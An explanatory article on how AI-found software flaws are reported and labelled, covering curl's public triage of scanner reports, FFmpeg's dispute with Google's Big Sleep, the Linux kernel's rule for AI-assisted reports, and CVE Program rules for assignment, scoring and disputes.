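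The two groups of reports were also selected differently. A researcher who writes to curl has usually picked one finding as worth sending, while the scanner sent everything it found. One would therefore expect more trivial findings in the second group even if the standard had stayed the same.

The share of real defects depends less on the maintainers' standard for a vulnerability. If they tighten it, some findings move from "vulnerability" to "just a bug", but both count as real. Readers can therefore compare the 91.1% with earlier figures to see whether curl's AI reports are becoming more accurate. To judge how many reports matter for security, they need to know which standard the maintainers applied at the time.

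### A serious flaw from the same scanner

OSS Scanner has found a serious flaw in curl as well as the trivial problems in the November batch. On 15 September, seven weeks before that batch, Luna Tong of Anthropic used it to find and report CVE-2026-92392, the high-severity use-after-free that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The attack works only if someone uploads data to that server.

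curl's security team confirmed the report within hours. In *Scrutinize our assessments* and the posts around it, Stenberg calls the flaw one of the worst in curl for a long time, and recommends the report and its reproducer to readers as "awesome". The team cut the release cycle from eight weeks to six to get the fix out sooner, and curl 8.23.0 followed on 14 October.

This flaw almost certainly matters more to curl's users than the five low-severity flaws combined, but adding it to the November batch would raise the share of accepted vulnerabilities only from 11.1% to 13.0% (six of 46). An acceptance rate counts a possible takeover of somebody's computer the same as a flaw that will probably never affect anyone.

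The September report also reached curl differently from the November batch. A named researcher sent a single flaw with a full demonstration, and the maintainers agreed within hours that it was a vulnerability. In November, an automated email delivered 45 reported flaws at once. The scanner's overall record on curl is better than its November batch, but how much better depends on what else Anthropic's staff found and held back or sent separately.

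### curl's public assessments

curl's maintainers have changed how they receive reports several times in 2026. At first the trouble was junk. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* describes how the project stopped paying rewards and left the bug bounty platform HackerOne, then returned to the platform a month later without the rewards. By April Stenberg could write that the "slop situation is not a problem anymore". More reports were arriving than before, their quality had improved, and the share that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities had risen above its 2024 level.

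That left the maintainers with too many good reports. Since 26 October they have required finders to submit suspected vulnerabilities of low or medium severity as public GitHub issues. Finders still report high and critical ones privately on HackerOne. Those who aren't sure of the severity can also use HackerOne, and the team will send them to GitHub if the flaw turns out to be minor. Over the last few years, the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions were below high severity.

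Each public issue carries a tag that shows where the decision stands:

- **vuln:ASSESS**: somebody claims or suspects a security problem, and the maintainers have not decided yet
- **vuln:NONE**: the maintainers see no vulnerability, or a risk below low, and treat the issue as just a bug
- **vuln:LOW** and **vuln:MEDIUM**: the maintainers have confirmed a vulnerability at that severity

Anyone can comment while an issue is under assessment and object afterwards. The maintainers will look again if an objection is convincing, so the November totals can still change. The tags make these totals unusually easy to check, since a reader who doubts that 36 findings were just bugs can open the issues and read the reasoning.

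A confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE ID and an advisory, which curl's maintainers write in public. They send the details to the CVE database only when they release a version with the fix, which can be several weeks later. Until then, anyone who watches curl's repository can read about the flaw, but the scanners that most companies rely on have no record to match.

Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time, which he calls unfortunate. In return, the maintainers hope more people will help. Whenever curl publishes a set of fixes, researchers with AI tools immediately search them for omissions and related mistakes, and Stenberg would rather they did this before the release than after. Each report still takes as much work, but the policy lets more people share it. It is not yet clear whether enough of them will.

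Some people worried that a finder might mistake a dangerous flaw for a minor one and post it in public. Stenberg considers the risk low because it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. The November batch fits that view, since the maintainers did not raise any of the ratings.

### FFmpeg and a video format from 1995

FFmpeg is software for decoding and converting video and audio. Browsers, YouTube and the VLC player use it, and volunteers write nearly all of it. In August 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep, its AI system for finding vulnerabilities, had found about 20 in open-source projects, including FFmpeg. PiunikaWeb (2025) describes the public quarrel that broke out that autumn.

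FFmpeg's developers objected most loudly to a report about LucasArts Smush, a video format from the 1990s. They posted on 30 October that the problem concerned the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a game from 1995 (Rudra, 2025, *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*). They called such findings "CVE slop". In another post they questioned whether very rich companies should use AI to search code that people write as a hobby and then leave the repairs to volunteers.

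The flaw appears to be the one in MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-59734* (2025), which credits Big Sleep as the finder. A crafted animation could make FFmpeg write to memory it had already released. FFmpeg's developers never denied that the defect was real. Niedermayer (2025) described the change in *ff-tmp-sanm-unhack (PR #20306)* as a fix for a "write after free" and credited Google Big Sleep.

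Although the game is so old that hardly anyone opens its files on purpose, an attacker can make a new file in its format and send it to somebody who has never heard of the game. According to the CVE record, FFmpeg could trigger the flaw just by checking whether a file was in this format. The format's obscurity therefore protected only people whose copy of FFmpeg left out that decoder.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* contains an argument much like FFmpeg's. If a file has one maintainer and hasn't changed for more than a year, the developers think the code probably has almost no users left, and they ask finders not to spend a maintainer's time on an unimportant report. The argument is stronger for a driver for very old hardware, which matters mainly to people who still own it, than for an FFmpeg decoder, because the sender of a file can choose which decoder runs.

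The flaw's severity is less clear. TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* describes it as minor, with a "medium-impact" rating, while the CVE record gives it a high score of 8.7. Google assigned both the CVE ID and the score. curl's maintainers, by contrast, assign the CVE IDs for their own project, so they could have treated the same finding as just a bug and not given it an ID, at least at first.

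### Google's deadline

FFmpeg's developers also objected to Google's timetable. Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team of vulnerability researchers, gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If a fix reaches users sooner, the team publishes the details 30 days after that. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced that the team would try adding an earlier step. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Google would name the project and the product and say when the 90 days would end, without giving technical details. Big Sleep would follow the same policy.

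Google had given its reasons in that announcement, months before the quarrel. Other companies build code from projects such as FFmpeg into their own products, and a fix can take a long time to reach them. An early notice tells those companies that a fix is on its way. People who took Google's side in the autumn added that attackers with similar AI tools would soon find the same flaws, and that a project so much of the internet depends on is responsible for its own security, whether or not its developers are paid.

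The 90-day deadline hardly mattered for this flaw. Google reported it on 20 August 2025, and Niedermayer wrote the fix the next day, well before the deadline of 18 November. The angry posts came more than two months after the fix. FFmpeg's complaint makes more sense as an objection to the accumulated work. Google sent several reports in August and September, each with a date for public disclosure but no patch. Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained another widely used library, libxml2, without pay, had complained earlier that year about spending hours sorting security reports with Google's researchers "breathing down the necks of volunteers".

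FFmpeg's reaction to a different company supports that reading. In April 2026 Anthropic sent the project fixes for flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that FFmpeg's official account thanked the company and said "there are real patches they sent". The developers wanted whoever could afford to run the search to do some of the repairs too, and didn't object to AI finding the flaws. That was a reasonable thing to ask of Google, but it has no bearing on whether the flaw was a vulnerability.

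### Linux's rule for bugs found with AI

People who find a suspected security bug in the Linux kernel normally send it to the maintainers of the affected code and to a private security list, so that attackers don't learn of it before there is a fix. This secrecy became a problem for the kernel's developers in spring 2026, when the list filled up with duplicate reports of AI-found bugs.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, answered Tarreau's draft of the new security documentation on 6 May. Torvalds liked the draft but wanted to go further and send anything found with regular AI tools to public lists. He argued that a bug somebody can find with more or less standard tools is by definition not secret. Kroah-Hartman agreed "violently" after two months of duplicate reports.

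Tarreau then separated two questions that this proposal had combined: whether a bug is a security bug, and where to report it. Any bug that breaks one of the kernel's guarantees is a security bug, whoever or whatever found it. The use of AI changes only where the report goes. Reports of bugs found without AI go to the maintainers and the private list, while reports of bugs found with AI's help go to the maintainers and the public lists, and never to the private one.

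Suppose a bug lets an ordinary user crash the whole machine, and two researchers find it, one by reading the code and the other with an AI model. Both have found a security bug, because it breaks the same guarantee in either case. The first researcher should report it privately and the second publicly. The reporting route doesn't determine whether the bug gets a CVE ID, because a team separate from the security team assigns those IDs.

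Under the wording Tarreau posted on 9 May, people who used AI to find a bug "must treat it as public". They should not publish the reproducer, but should say that they have one and let the maintainers ask for it privately. Torvalds merged the new documents for Linux 7.1, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines*. Later that month, he described the private list as "almost entirely unmanageable" because of the duplicates.

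Joshua Peisach disagreed in a reply on the thread about Tarreau's draft, accepting that anyone could in theory find these bugs but pointing out that the same is true of every bug in open-source code. Peisach argued that a public report draws attention to a flaw few people knew about, and gave the example of Dirty Frag, a kernel flaw that somebody published on GitHub and promoted with its own web address before it had a patch or a CVE. Peisach also asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since a codebase contains only a finite number of bugs.

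Kroah-Hartman had also argued that AI companies feed their models' output into later models, which makes the findings public. Peisach reasonably replied that somebody would still have to go looking for the bug. The duplicate reports are better evidence that these bugs aren't secret. If several honest researchers report the same flaw on the same day, an attacker with the same tools has probably found it or soon will. But a bug may still be secret if finding it took weeks of expert guidance and a model that few people can use, and the rule makes no exception for such bugs.

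Withholding the reproducer gives only partial protection. Tarreau noted that AI tools are good at writing reproducers, so an attacker may be able to generate one from the public description. But the kernel's developers never kept fixes secret for long. They normally hold back a finished fix for a private bug for at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and they release fixes for public bugs immediately. An AI-assisted finder therefore mainly gives up secrecy while the developers are still working on the fix.

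The current Linux kernel documentation includes instructions meant to shorten that period. It asks finders to have their AI tool write a fix, and to test both the fix and the reproducer before reporting anything. If the tool can't produce a working reproducer, they should seriously doubt that the bug is real. The documentation also warns that AI-written reports often go "to great lengths inventing theoretical consequences", and tells finders to stick to what they can verify. Its advice that finders who are unsure whether something is a security bug should "err on the side of reporting privately" is hard to reconcile with the AI rule, and the text doesn't explain what to do if they are unsure and also used AI.

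curl's maintainers, who face the same flood, divide reports by severity and pay no attention to how somebody found the flaw. Under their October policy, a flaw like the one that Luna Tong reported in September would still go through the private tracker. If Tong had used the same scanner to find an equally serious flaw in the Linux kernel, the kernel's rule would have sent the report to a public mailing list, without the reproducer.

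## Assigning a CVE: what the rules require and what they leave to judgment

curl is its own CNA, so its maintainers decided both that five of the November findings were vulnerabilities and that those five would get CVE IDs. Every CNA works under the same operational rules, which the CVE Program last revised in August 2026. Version 4.2.0 took effect on 25 August and does not apply retroactively to existing IDs.

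In the rules, MUST marks a duty, SHOULD a recommendation, and MAY a free choice. Most of the rules on what counts as a vulnerability are recommendations. The duties mostly concern procedure, such as whom to ask first and how quickly to answer.

### The official definition

The rules define a vulnerability in two parts. The first covers "one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", with a "negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability", and the second covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Only a semicolon joins them, which leaves unclear whether a flaw must meet both, but examples elsewhere in the rules suggest that one is enough.

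"Can be exploited" refers to a possibility, so nobody has to demonstrate an attack. A CNA SHOULD assign an ID if it has "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product is within its scope. A use-after-free that a testing tool detects in Firefox can qualify even if nobody has tried to exploit it.

The harm has to be a security impact, and CNAs SHOULD NOT call a behaviour a vulnerability without one. The rules give three examples: more access for an attacker, less availability of the target, or some other breach of a security policy. They set no minimum amount of harm, so a malformed picture that crashes the thumbnail program on somebody's laptop can meet the test by making the program briefly unavailable. The maintainers of binutils and curl set their own minimum.

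A security policy can be explicit, such as a written threat model, or implicit, such as the unwritten expectation that a photo viewer won't send its user's pictures to strangers. Because implicit policies count, a supplier can't keep all its flaws from counting as vulnerabilities by promising nothing. But the rules don't specify whose expectations count, and they list this among the questions that CNAs have to judge for themselves.

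There is more specific advice on a few types of flaw:

- Attacks that need physical access SHOULD NOT count, unless the product claims to resist them.
- Attacks that merely flood a target with traffic SHOULD NOT count, although the lack of a common defence against them MAY.
- Ways around an "inherently imperfect" protection SHOULD NOT count, unless the protection is fundamentally ineffective or its code has a specific vulnerability.
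- Insecure default settings SHOULD count if they allow direct exploitation or make the product behave in an unexpected way.

The CVE Program expanded its advice on default settings in version 4.2.0. Ordinary Ubuntu users could exploit the HFS+ flaw because the default settings let them mount a crafted disk. If the new wording had existed in early 2025, Canonical could have used it to record that default as a vulnerability in Ubuntu, whatever the kernel's developers thought of the faulty code. Christian Brauner, who helps maintain the kernel's file-system code, made a similar point at the time: "This is a CVE against a distro." Kroah-Hartman (2025), who is on the kernel's CVE team, agreed in reply to reject the CVE.

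If a CNA has made a reasonable effort and still can't decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability, it SHOULD assign an ID so that people can refer to the problem while they discuss it. A CNA that is confident there is no security impact SHOULD NOT assign one. Whether a flaw gets an ID therefore depends largely on how much doubt a CNA will accept before it calls itself confident. curl's maintainers class some findings as just bugs even though they can imagine a minuscule risk, while the kernel's CVE team assigns an ID whenever it has doubts.

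### When a supplier says yes, and when it says no

If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs SHOULD agree. The same applies if the supplier changes a default setting to fix a vulnerability. No rule recommends that other CNAs agree with a supplier that denies its product has a vulnerability.

Other CNAs should therefore accept curl's verdict that five findings in the November batch are vulnerabilities. They are free to disagree about the 36 findings that curl's maintainers called just bugs, but they must still give curl the first chance to assign an ID. The rules give no reason for this difference, but a likely one is that suppliers seldom invent flaws in their own products and are sometimes reluctant to admit real ones.

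### First refusal

The CNA with the most appropriate scope MUST get the first opportunity to assign an ID. After the last full rewrite of the rules, in 2024, the CVE Program's secretariat pointed out that this CNA "also gets the first opportunity to not assign". The next step depends on whether the flaw is already public.

| Is the flaw public? | What the CNA does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
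| Yes | Refuses in advance, refuses within 72 hours, or does not reply within 72 hours | A Root MUST decide whether there is a vulnerability. If there is, it MUST direct a CNA of last resort or another suitable CNA to assign an ID, within 72 hours of learning about the refusal |
| No | Decides that there is no vulnerability | The person asking for the ID MUST use the dispute procedure |
| No | Agrees that there is a vulnerability but chooses not to assign an ID | The requester MAY assign one if it is a CNA with suitable scope, or MAY ask a CNA of last resort |
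| No | Does not reply | No specific route, but CNAs MUST answer requests "in a timely manner" |

Suppose the author of the thumbnail program is a CNA, and a researcher privately asks for an ID for the crash. If the author replies that it is only a bug, the researcher has to open a dispute. If the researcher had already described the crash on a blog, the same reply would oblige a Root to make its own decision. Speed matters once a flaw is public because users need a way to look it up, but the rule also gives a frustrated researcher a reason to publish.

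Because curl's maintainers now receive most reports as public issues, the flaw is usually already public when they refuse to assign an ID. If someone asked for an ID for one of the 36 bugs and curl refused, a Root would have to rule on it. The rules don't say who should inform the Root, so in practice little will happen unless the requester follows up.

Since August, a CNA that accepts requests only under terms that restrict disclosure "effectively waives" its first claim. For example, a company can't require finders to sign a secrecy agreement before requesting an ID and then object when someone else assigns it. A supplier that isn't a CNA has no first claim. A CNA SHOULD still try to notify that supplier, but a CNA of last resort MAY skip this step to save effort.

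The HFS+ case shows how the 72-hour limit can lead to a dispute. Attila Szasz, who found the flaw, reported it to the kernel's security team in November 2024. Canonical reserved an ID in January and published its advisory on 18 March 2025. The kernel's CVE team claimed the ID on 24 March. Szasz (2025) later argued in *Linux kernel* that the team had missed its deadline by that date. Kroah-Hartman answered that nobody had contacted the CVE team, which has its own address. The CVE Program transferred the ID to the kernel's developers.

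Kroah-Hartman had the better argument under the rules, because the CNA with the first claim MUST be contacted before its failure to respond can count against it. Even if the deadline had passed, the decision would have gone to a Root, not to Canonical. But the finder had written to the kernel's official security address in November and understandably thought the developers knew.

The Linux kernel's developers claim more authority than the CVE Program's rules give them. According to the kernel documentation's *CVEs*, nobody should treat a CVE ID for a supported kernel as valid if a group other than the kernel's CVE team assigned it. Under the program's rules, that team decides first, but if it refuses to assign an ID, a Root can overrule it and have another CNA assign one.

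### Telling one flaw from two

CNAs SHOULD give separate IDs to vulnerabilities that are "Independently Fixable", which roughly means that a developer could fix one without fixing the other. If an AI scanner sends eight reports about the thumbnail program, and all of them describe real vulnerabilities, the number of IDs should depend on how many of those vulnerabilities can be fixed independently.

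| Reports | Cause | New CVE IDs | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The program miscalculates a picture's size, and only because of that it writes past the end of its memory. The scanner reported both steps | 1 | Fully interdependent flaws MUST share an ID |
| 3 | Three features crash because they all use one faulty function | 1 | One fix removes all three crashes, so there is one vulnerability |
| 2 | A programmer made the same mistake in the code for PNG files and again in the code for GIF files | 2 | Each needs its own fix, so they SHOULD have different IDs |
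| 1 | A separate video program contains a copy of the faulty function | 0 | Products that share the vulnerable code MUST share the ID |

The eight reports lead to four CVE IDs. If the CNA can't tell whether the PNG and GIF mistakes in the same product can be fixed independently, it SHOULD assign them a single ID, which reduces the total to three. If it can't tell whether a different product, the video program, shares the faulty code (perhaps because the source is secret), it SHOULD assign a separate ID, which raises the total to five.

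Another rule covers products that are vulnerable because they use somebody else's function or specification. If there is a secure way to use it, every product known to use it insecurely MUST get its own ID. If there isn't, the fault is in the original, and all the affected products MUST share one ID. A common programming mistake can therefore produce dozens of IDs, even though a bad specification affecting just as many products would produce only one.

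Rollup CVEs, which use one ID for many separately fixed bugs, are hard to reconcile with these rules. Mozilla uses them for some of the memory errors in Firefox. Grouping the bugs doesn't break a requirement, because using different IDs is a SHOULD, and CNAs MAY also merge IDs they have already assigned.

The best defence of a rollup is that nobody has analysed the bugs one by one. The engineers believe that some are exploitable but don't know which, so they have not identified separate vulnerabilities. That defence is weaker if they have rated every bug individually. In either case, the CNA SHOULD explain how the ID relates to the fixes if readers need the explanation to understand the ID. The CNA MAY put the explanation in the record, which would at least let readers see how many bugs the ID covers.

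### How the Linux kernel's developers assign CVE IDs

The kernel's developers became a CNA in February 2024, largely because they objected to how outsiders were assigning IDs to kernel bugs. The number of kernel CVEs then rose roughly thirteenfold, from about 20 a month to about 60 a week (Melotti 2025, *Linux CVE workgroup*). The team also assigned more than 1,300 IDs to older fixes. By 2025 the kernel project was issuing more CVEs than any other CNA (LWN, *Kroah-Hartman*).

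The kernel's CVE team calls itself "overly cautious" and says it assigns IDs to "any bugfix that they identify". The developers say they do this because the rest of the system depends on the kernel, so "almost any bug might be exploitable", often in ways that nobody notices when fixing the bug.

In practice, the team is more selective than that. In the first four months, it assigned 863 IDs from 16,514 code changes, or about 5%, and then withdrew 65 of those IDs after objections. These figures come from *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* (Jones, 2024), which a reader quotes in *7.5% of kernel "CVEs" rejected on further examination* (ewen, 2024).

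Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Linux CVE assignment process*, describes how the team chooses which fixes get a CVE ID. Its three core members separately review the fixes that go into each stable release, a version meant for general use. Kroah-Hartman reads the changes in an email program, another member asks large language models and checks their answers, and the third combines automatic text searches with manual review. A fix gets an ID if at least two members vote for it. If only one does but an outside reviewer agrees, the team looks at the fix again.

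The team votes to assign CVE IDs to fixes for crashes that a user can trigger, memory errors, leaks of secrets, denial of service and ways around security checks. It also includes many bugs that only make the kernel print a warning. Such a bug is harmless on most computers, but some administrators set the kernel to stop the machine at any warning, because they would rather restart it than let it run in an unexpected state. Kroah-Hartman says a few billion devices use this setting. Without it, the team would assign far fewer IDs.

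Bugs that lose or corrupt data don't get a CVE ID. Kroah-Hartman would like to include them but says the CVE Program's definition doesn't allow it. The definition does mention integrity and availability, both of which data loss harms, but it probably excludes these bugs because a disk error that destroys files by accident gives an attacker nothing to exploit. If a user could deliberately trigger the error to destroy someone else's files, it would fit the definition well.

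Two of the kernel's other practices differ from what the rules recommend. CNAs SHOULD assign IDs to vulnerabilities, not to fixes, whether or not a fix exists. The kernel's team assigns IDs automatically only once a fix is in a stable release, usually one or two weeks later, though a finder can ask for an ID earlier. The team also identifies each vulnerability by the change that fixed it. The Linux kernel documentation says that many problems take several fixes and that ideally all of those fixes would have IDs, so one underlying problem can have several CVEs.

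### Kernel CVEs for bugs outside the threat model

The kernel's threat model is much narrower than its CVE practice. An engineer at CIQ, a company that sells a version of Linux, had a set of Anthropic's Claude models assess all 481 kernel CVEs published in the first three weeks of July 2026. The results, reported in *432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Alsawaf, 2026), include one bug that occurs only with a debugging option that is off in ordinary kernels, another that occurs only if root changes a particular setting, and a third that requires the privilege to load new code into the kernel. The threat model, which was two months old by then, excludes all three situations.

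AI models made these assessments, and Alsawaf reports that later rounds of checking corrected mistakes in earlier ones, so some of the one-line reasons may be wrong. But there are enough examples to suggest that the team doesn't use the threat model as a filter.

Developers have tried to bring the two closer together for disk images. When Kroah-Hartman rejected the HFS+ CVE in April 2025, he wrote that the team would "try to not assign CVEs going forward" for bugs that only a crafted image can trigger. He also offered to withdraw any such CVEs that people found among the 5,000 or so already assigned to the kernel. Someone objected in the thread *REJECTED* that the decision was inconsistent with "treating most bugs as potentially exploitable". Six months later, Szasz noticed that the team had recently assigned CVEs to a batch of HFS and HFS+ bugs that also needed a malformed file system.

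Under the more precise rule in Kroah-Hartman's February 2026 post, a bug that depends on a corrupted image gets no CVE ID unless the administrator first ran the file system's checking program and it found nothing wrong. The May threat model drops most of that exception. It excludes crafted images in general and mentions the checking program only as one reason for doing so.

Kroah-Hartman also suggested the patch that created the threat model, so the people behind the two policies overlap. Tarreau wrote the threat model to "ease decision on the reporter's side" about whether to treat a bug as a security problem. The CVE team reviews existing fixes and asks whether any user might need to know about them, so a kernel CVE doesn't show that the bug violated one of the kernel's guarantees. These different purposes explain why a broad list and a narrow one can coexist, but not why the developers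 use the word "vulnerability" for both.

In *432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026), David Wheeler defends assigning CVEs broadly. He works for the Linux Foundation but was giving a personal view. He argues that Linux runs on everything from watches to supercomputers, so its developers can't know whether a bug matters on a particular system. He adds that AI is getting very good at turning minor bugs into vulnerabilities, so dismissing a minor bug is riskier.

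Each CVE creates work for the people who have to decide what to do about it. A cloud provider, in Melotti's example, can't simply restart its machines whenever a fix appears. It has to choose between ignoring the bug, adding the fix to its own older kernel, and patching the kernel while it runs. Alsawaf's models rated none of the 481 July CVEs as needing an emergency patch on ordinary systems, but they rated a few as urgent for particular setups. One of these let the guest in a certain type of virtual machine take over the host. The initial assessment cost about $192, not counting later work such as checking whether attackers could combine several flaws.

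Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, recommends installing every stable update. Those who can't should compare the files named in each CVE record with the files they use, which normally leaves about 10% of the CVEs. This filtering is sensible for a company that can automate it, but it removes only the irrelevant records and doesn't rank the rest.

The thread's title refers to the 432 kernel CVEs that appeared in about 31 hours on 19 and 20 July. They appeared together because Kroah-Hartman had fallen behind during six weeks of conferences and holidays and spent part of a weekend catching up. Language models were also finding more bugs, and he expected dealing with them to take at least 18 months. But the date on a kernel CVE mostly reflects when the team processed it rather than when the bug was found.

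### Who sets the severity score

A CNA that assigns an ID doesn't have to say how severe the flaw is. The rules require a record to name an affected product, describe the flaw, state its type or cause, and link to a public source, but a CVSS score is optional. *CVSS is dead to us*, a post on Stenberg's blog, originally implied that a score was required, as heise online's *Vulnerability assessment* notes.

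curl's maintainers publish their own ratings but no CVSS score, because a single number can't describe the risk in all the places where people use curl. According to *CVSS is dead to us*, others then add a score to the record. The NVD's staff used to do this, and CISA took over. CISA is an Authorized Data Publisher, which means that it can add information to other organizations' CVE records in a separate part of the record, without asking them.

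In December 2024 curl's maintainers announced CVE-2024-11053 as a low-severity flaw. After CISA added a score, several security websites reported a "CRITICAL curl security flaw", and the maintainers learned from the news coverage that the flaw was being called critical.

CISA was still adding scores in January 2026. The GCVE vulnerability database's copy of the record for another curl flaw, CVE-2025-13034, shows a score of 5.9, or medium. The formula behind the score is exact, but it depends on judgments. It gives this flaw about 2.2 points for how easy it is to attack and 3.6 for the harm, because the scorer rated the possible damage to data integrity as "high". Changing that rating to "low" would cut the harm to 1.4 points and the total to 3.7, which is low severity.

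The kernel's team doesn't give its CVEs scores or severity ratings. Kroah-Hartman writes that anyone who scores a kernel CVE without knowing exactly how the reader uses Linux "is lying to you". His example is a USB driver flaw, which hardly matters on a server that nobody can physically reach. Kernel developers have asked NIST to stop scoring their CVEs. Alsawaf agrees that CVSS scores do little to separate flaws that matter from those that are theoretical or affect almost nobody.

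NIST cut back its scoring in April because of its workload, not because of these complaints. Its staff now give priority to three groups of vulnerabilities, which eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) lists:

- those in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit
- those that affect US federal systems
- those in software that the government has defined as critical

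NIST no longer routinely rescores CVEs, but it can still score a curl or kernel flaw in one of these groups, because neither project supplies its own score. Users can email NIST to request a score for any other CVE, and its staff will add one if they have time. NIST also moved its backlog of unanalysed entries from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

A company whose repair deadlines depend on severity should therefore check who supplied each score. If a product's supplier is a CNA, the score may be the supplier's own, with no separate rating from NIST. The score for a curl flaw may come from CISA staff who disagree with the maintainers. The company also needs a rule for flaws with no score, since a missing score may only mean that nobody had time to fill in the form.

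## Contesting a label

Anyone can challenge a CNA's decision, including people with no role in the CVE Program. A finder may think a project has refused an ID for a real vulnerability, or a maintainer may discover that an outsider has published a CVE for intended behavior in the software. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* allow disputes over whether a vulnerability exists, whether it should have an ID, and anything in the record.

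A maintainer can use this procedure to dispute a severity score in the CVE record, but not NIST's own score in the NVD or the rating in a GitHub advisory. The maintainer has to ask NIST or GitHub to change those.

### The steps of a dispute

A separate dispute policy governs the procedure. Version 2.0 took effect on 2 July 2025, according to the *CNA Rules* page of VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA. The operational rules of August 2026 still refer readers to the policy but don't give a version number.

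The CVE Program adopted version 1.0 in September 2022 and published it alongside the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (2025). It set out these steps:

1. The person who objects writes down the reasons and sends them to the CNA responsible for the record. Useful evidence includes test results, discussions in the bug tracker and the project's security policy.
2. The CNA acknowledges the dispute within three working days and decides within another five. It can take longer if it tells everyone involved. If the extension exceeds 15 working days, the objector may go to the Root.
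3. A CNA that accepts the objection changes the record. A CNA that rejects it explains the decision in writing. An objector who is still unhappy can escalate.
4. The Root follows the same procedure, and after it the Top-Level Root, which oversees a whole branch of the program. MITRE and CISA each run one.
5. The Council of Roots, which sits above the separate branches, can take up the case if it wants to. Its decision is final. If it declines, the Top-Level Root's decision stands.

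Under the time limits in version 1.0, a dispute that went through a CNA, a Root and a Top-Level Root would have taken 24 working days without extensions. Those limits may have changed, so anyone filing a dispute now should check the current text. The 2025 revision made "adjudicator" an official term, and MITRE now uses similar language when it rules on a case.

GitHub's *How to request a change to a CVE record* recommends a dispute only if the CNA doesn't answer or the two sides can't agree. The CVE Program's list of partners shows which Root oversees each CNA. For most CNAs, that Root is MITRE, so a dispute has one fewer level to go through.

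The first person to judge a dispute therefore works for the organization that made the disputed decision. If FFmpeg's developers had wanted to lower the 8.7 score on the LucasArts flaw, they would have had to start with Google, which had found the flaw and set the score. Starting with the CNA makes sense for simple errors, which it can correct without involving anyone else, but it is less reassuring when the CNA has a stake in the answer.

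If a supplier that is a CNA refuses a finder's request for an ID and then confirms its refusal, MITRE handles the case as CNA of last resort. MITRE puts the request in the same queue as any other and spends no more effort on it than it would if the supplier weren't a CNA.

### What a "disputed" tag changes

A dispute over a published record can end in three ways: the CNA keeps the record, with or without corrections; tags it "disputed"; or rejects it, which withdraws the claim that the ID identifies a vulnerability.

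Under the 2022 policy, the CNA of last resort could add the tag itself if an objection was valid but the responsible CNA refused to change the record. The CVE Program also published some records with the tag from the start, when people agreed that a bug existed but disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability. Under the policy, a patch does not prove there was a vulnerability, which matters to maintainers who fix a bug before disputing its label.

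Whoever adds the tag must explain the disagreement in the record. CVE Program members must show both the tag and the explanation when they display the record. VulDB, for example, adds the objector's statement to its public entry, so it asks people to keep the statement short and professional.

But a disputed record is still published. *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the CVE Program's podcast We Speak CVE, distinguishes the "disputed" tag from the "rejected" state and explains that the tag can be temporary or indefinite. The record keeps a working ID and its list of affected products, so a scanner can still raise an alert. Only members of the program are required to display the tag, so a user whose scanner shows just an ID and a score may never learn that anyone objected. A contract that promises a fix for every CVE also covers disputed ones, unless it makes an exception.

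The tag is most useful when both sides are partly right. Suppose a CNA publishes a record for the crash in the thumbnail program, and the program's author objects that the crash is harmless on a laptop. With both views in the record, the photo-sharing site can install the fix at once and the laptop user can wait. Rejecting the record would leave the site without a warning.

The CVE Board (2025) discussed what to do about records that stay disputed forever, according to its minutes for 1 October 2025. Some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final decision. Others preferred to show both sides and let users decide based on how they run the software. In March 2026, guests on the We Speak CVE episode *CVE Record Disputes Explained* discussed why leaving some disputes visible can be healthy.

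Disputes are rare. Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, went through the public history of CVE records on 7 January 2026 and published the counts in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026).

| Year in the CVE ID | Total records | Still tagged "disputed" | Rejected after a dispute tag | Rejected after publication, with no dispute tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 | 69 |
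| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 | 108 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 | 85 |

Only 138 records for 2025, or about one in 300, had ever carried the tag, and 13% of those were later rejected. The rejection rate was 12% for 2023 but 44% for 2024, and Beardsley doesn't explain the difference. CNAs also rejected 1,545 unpublished IDs from 2025, typically because they had reserved an ID and then found the flaw was a duplicate or not a vulnerability.

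The low number of disputes doesn't show that the records are accurate. Beardsley suggests that most CVEs may be fine, or that the procedure may be so tiresome that people use it only when they are very annoyed. A critical study reported by SecurityBrief US supports the second explanation, finding that many maintainers fix the reported bug because that is easier than contesting the CVE. Those records go undisputed even though the maintainers disagree with them.

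### A hostname that starts with a dot

On 10 February 2026, curl's maintainers received their first CVE dispute since the project became a CNA. The finder had reported a flaw two months earlier and wanted a CVE ID for it. Stenberg describes what followed in *a CVE dispute*.

The flaw was in how curl checks a server's certificate, which lists the website names the server may use. A wildcard certificate for *.example.com covers names such as www.example.com. It should not cover ".example.com", with nothing before the dot, but curl accepted that name. The error affected only copies of curl up to version 8.17.0 that were built with certain encryption libraries.

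The maintainers fixed the error on 8 December 2025 and added tests to keep it from coming back. Nobody disputed that the bug was real, but the maintainers discussed whether it deserved a CVE and decided that it did not.

An attacker would have needed several unlikely things to happen:

- curl has to connect to a name that starts with a dot. A user is unlikely to type one, although a malicious server could redirect curl to it.
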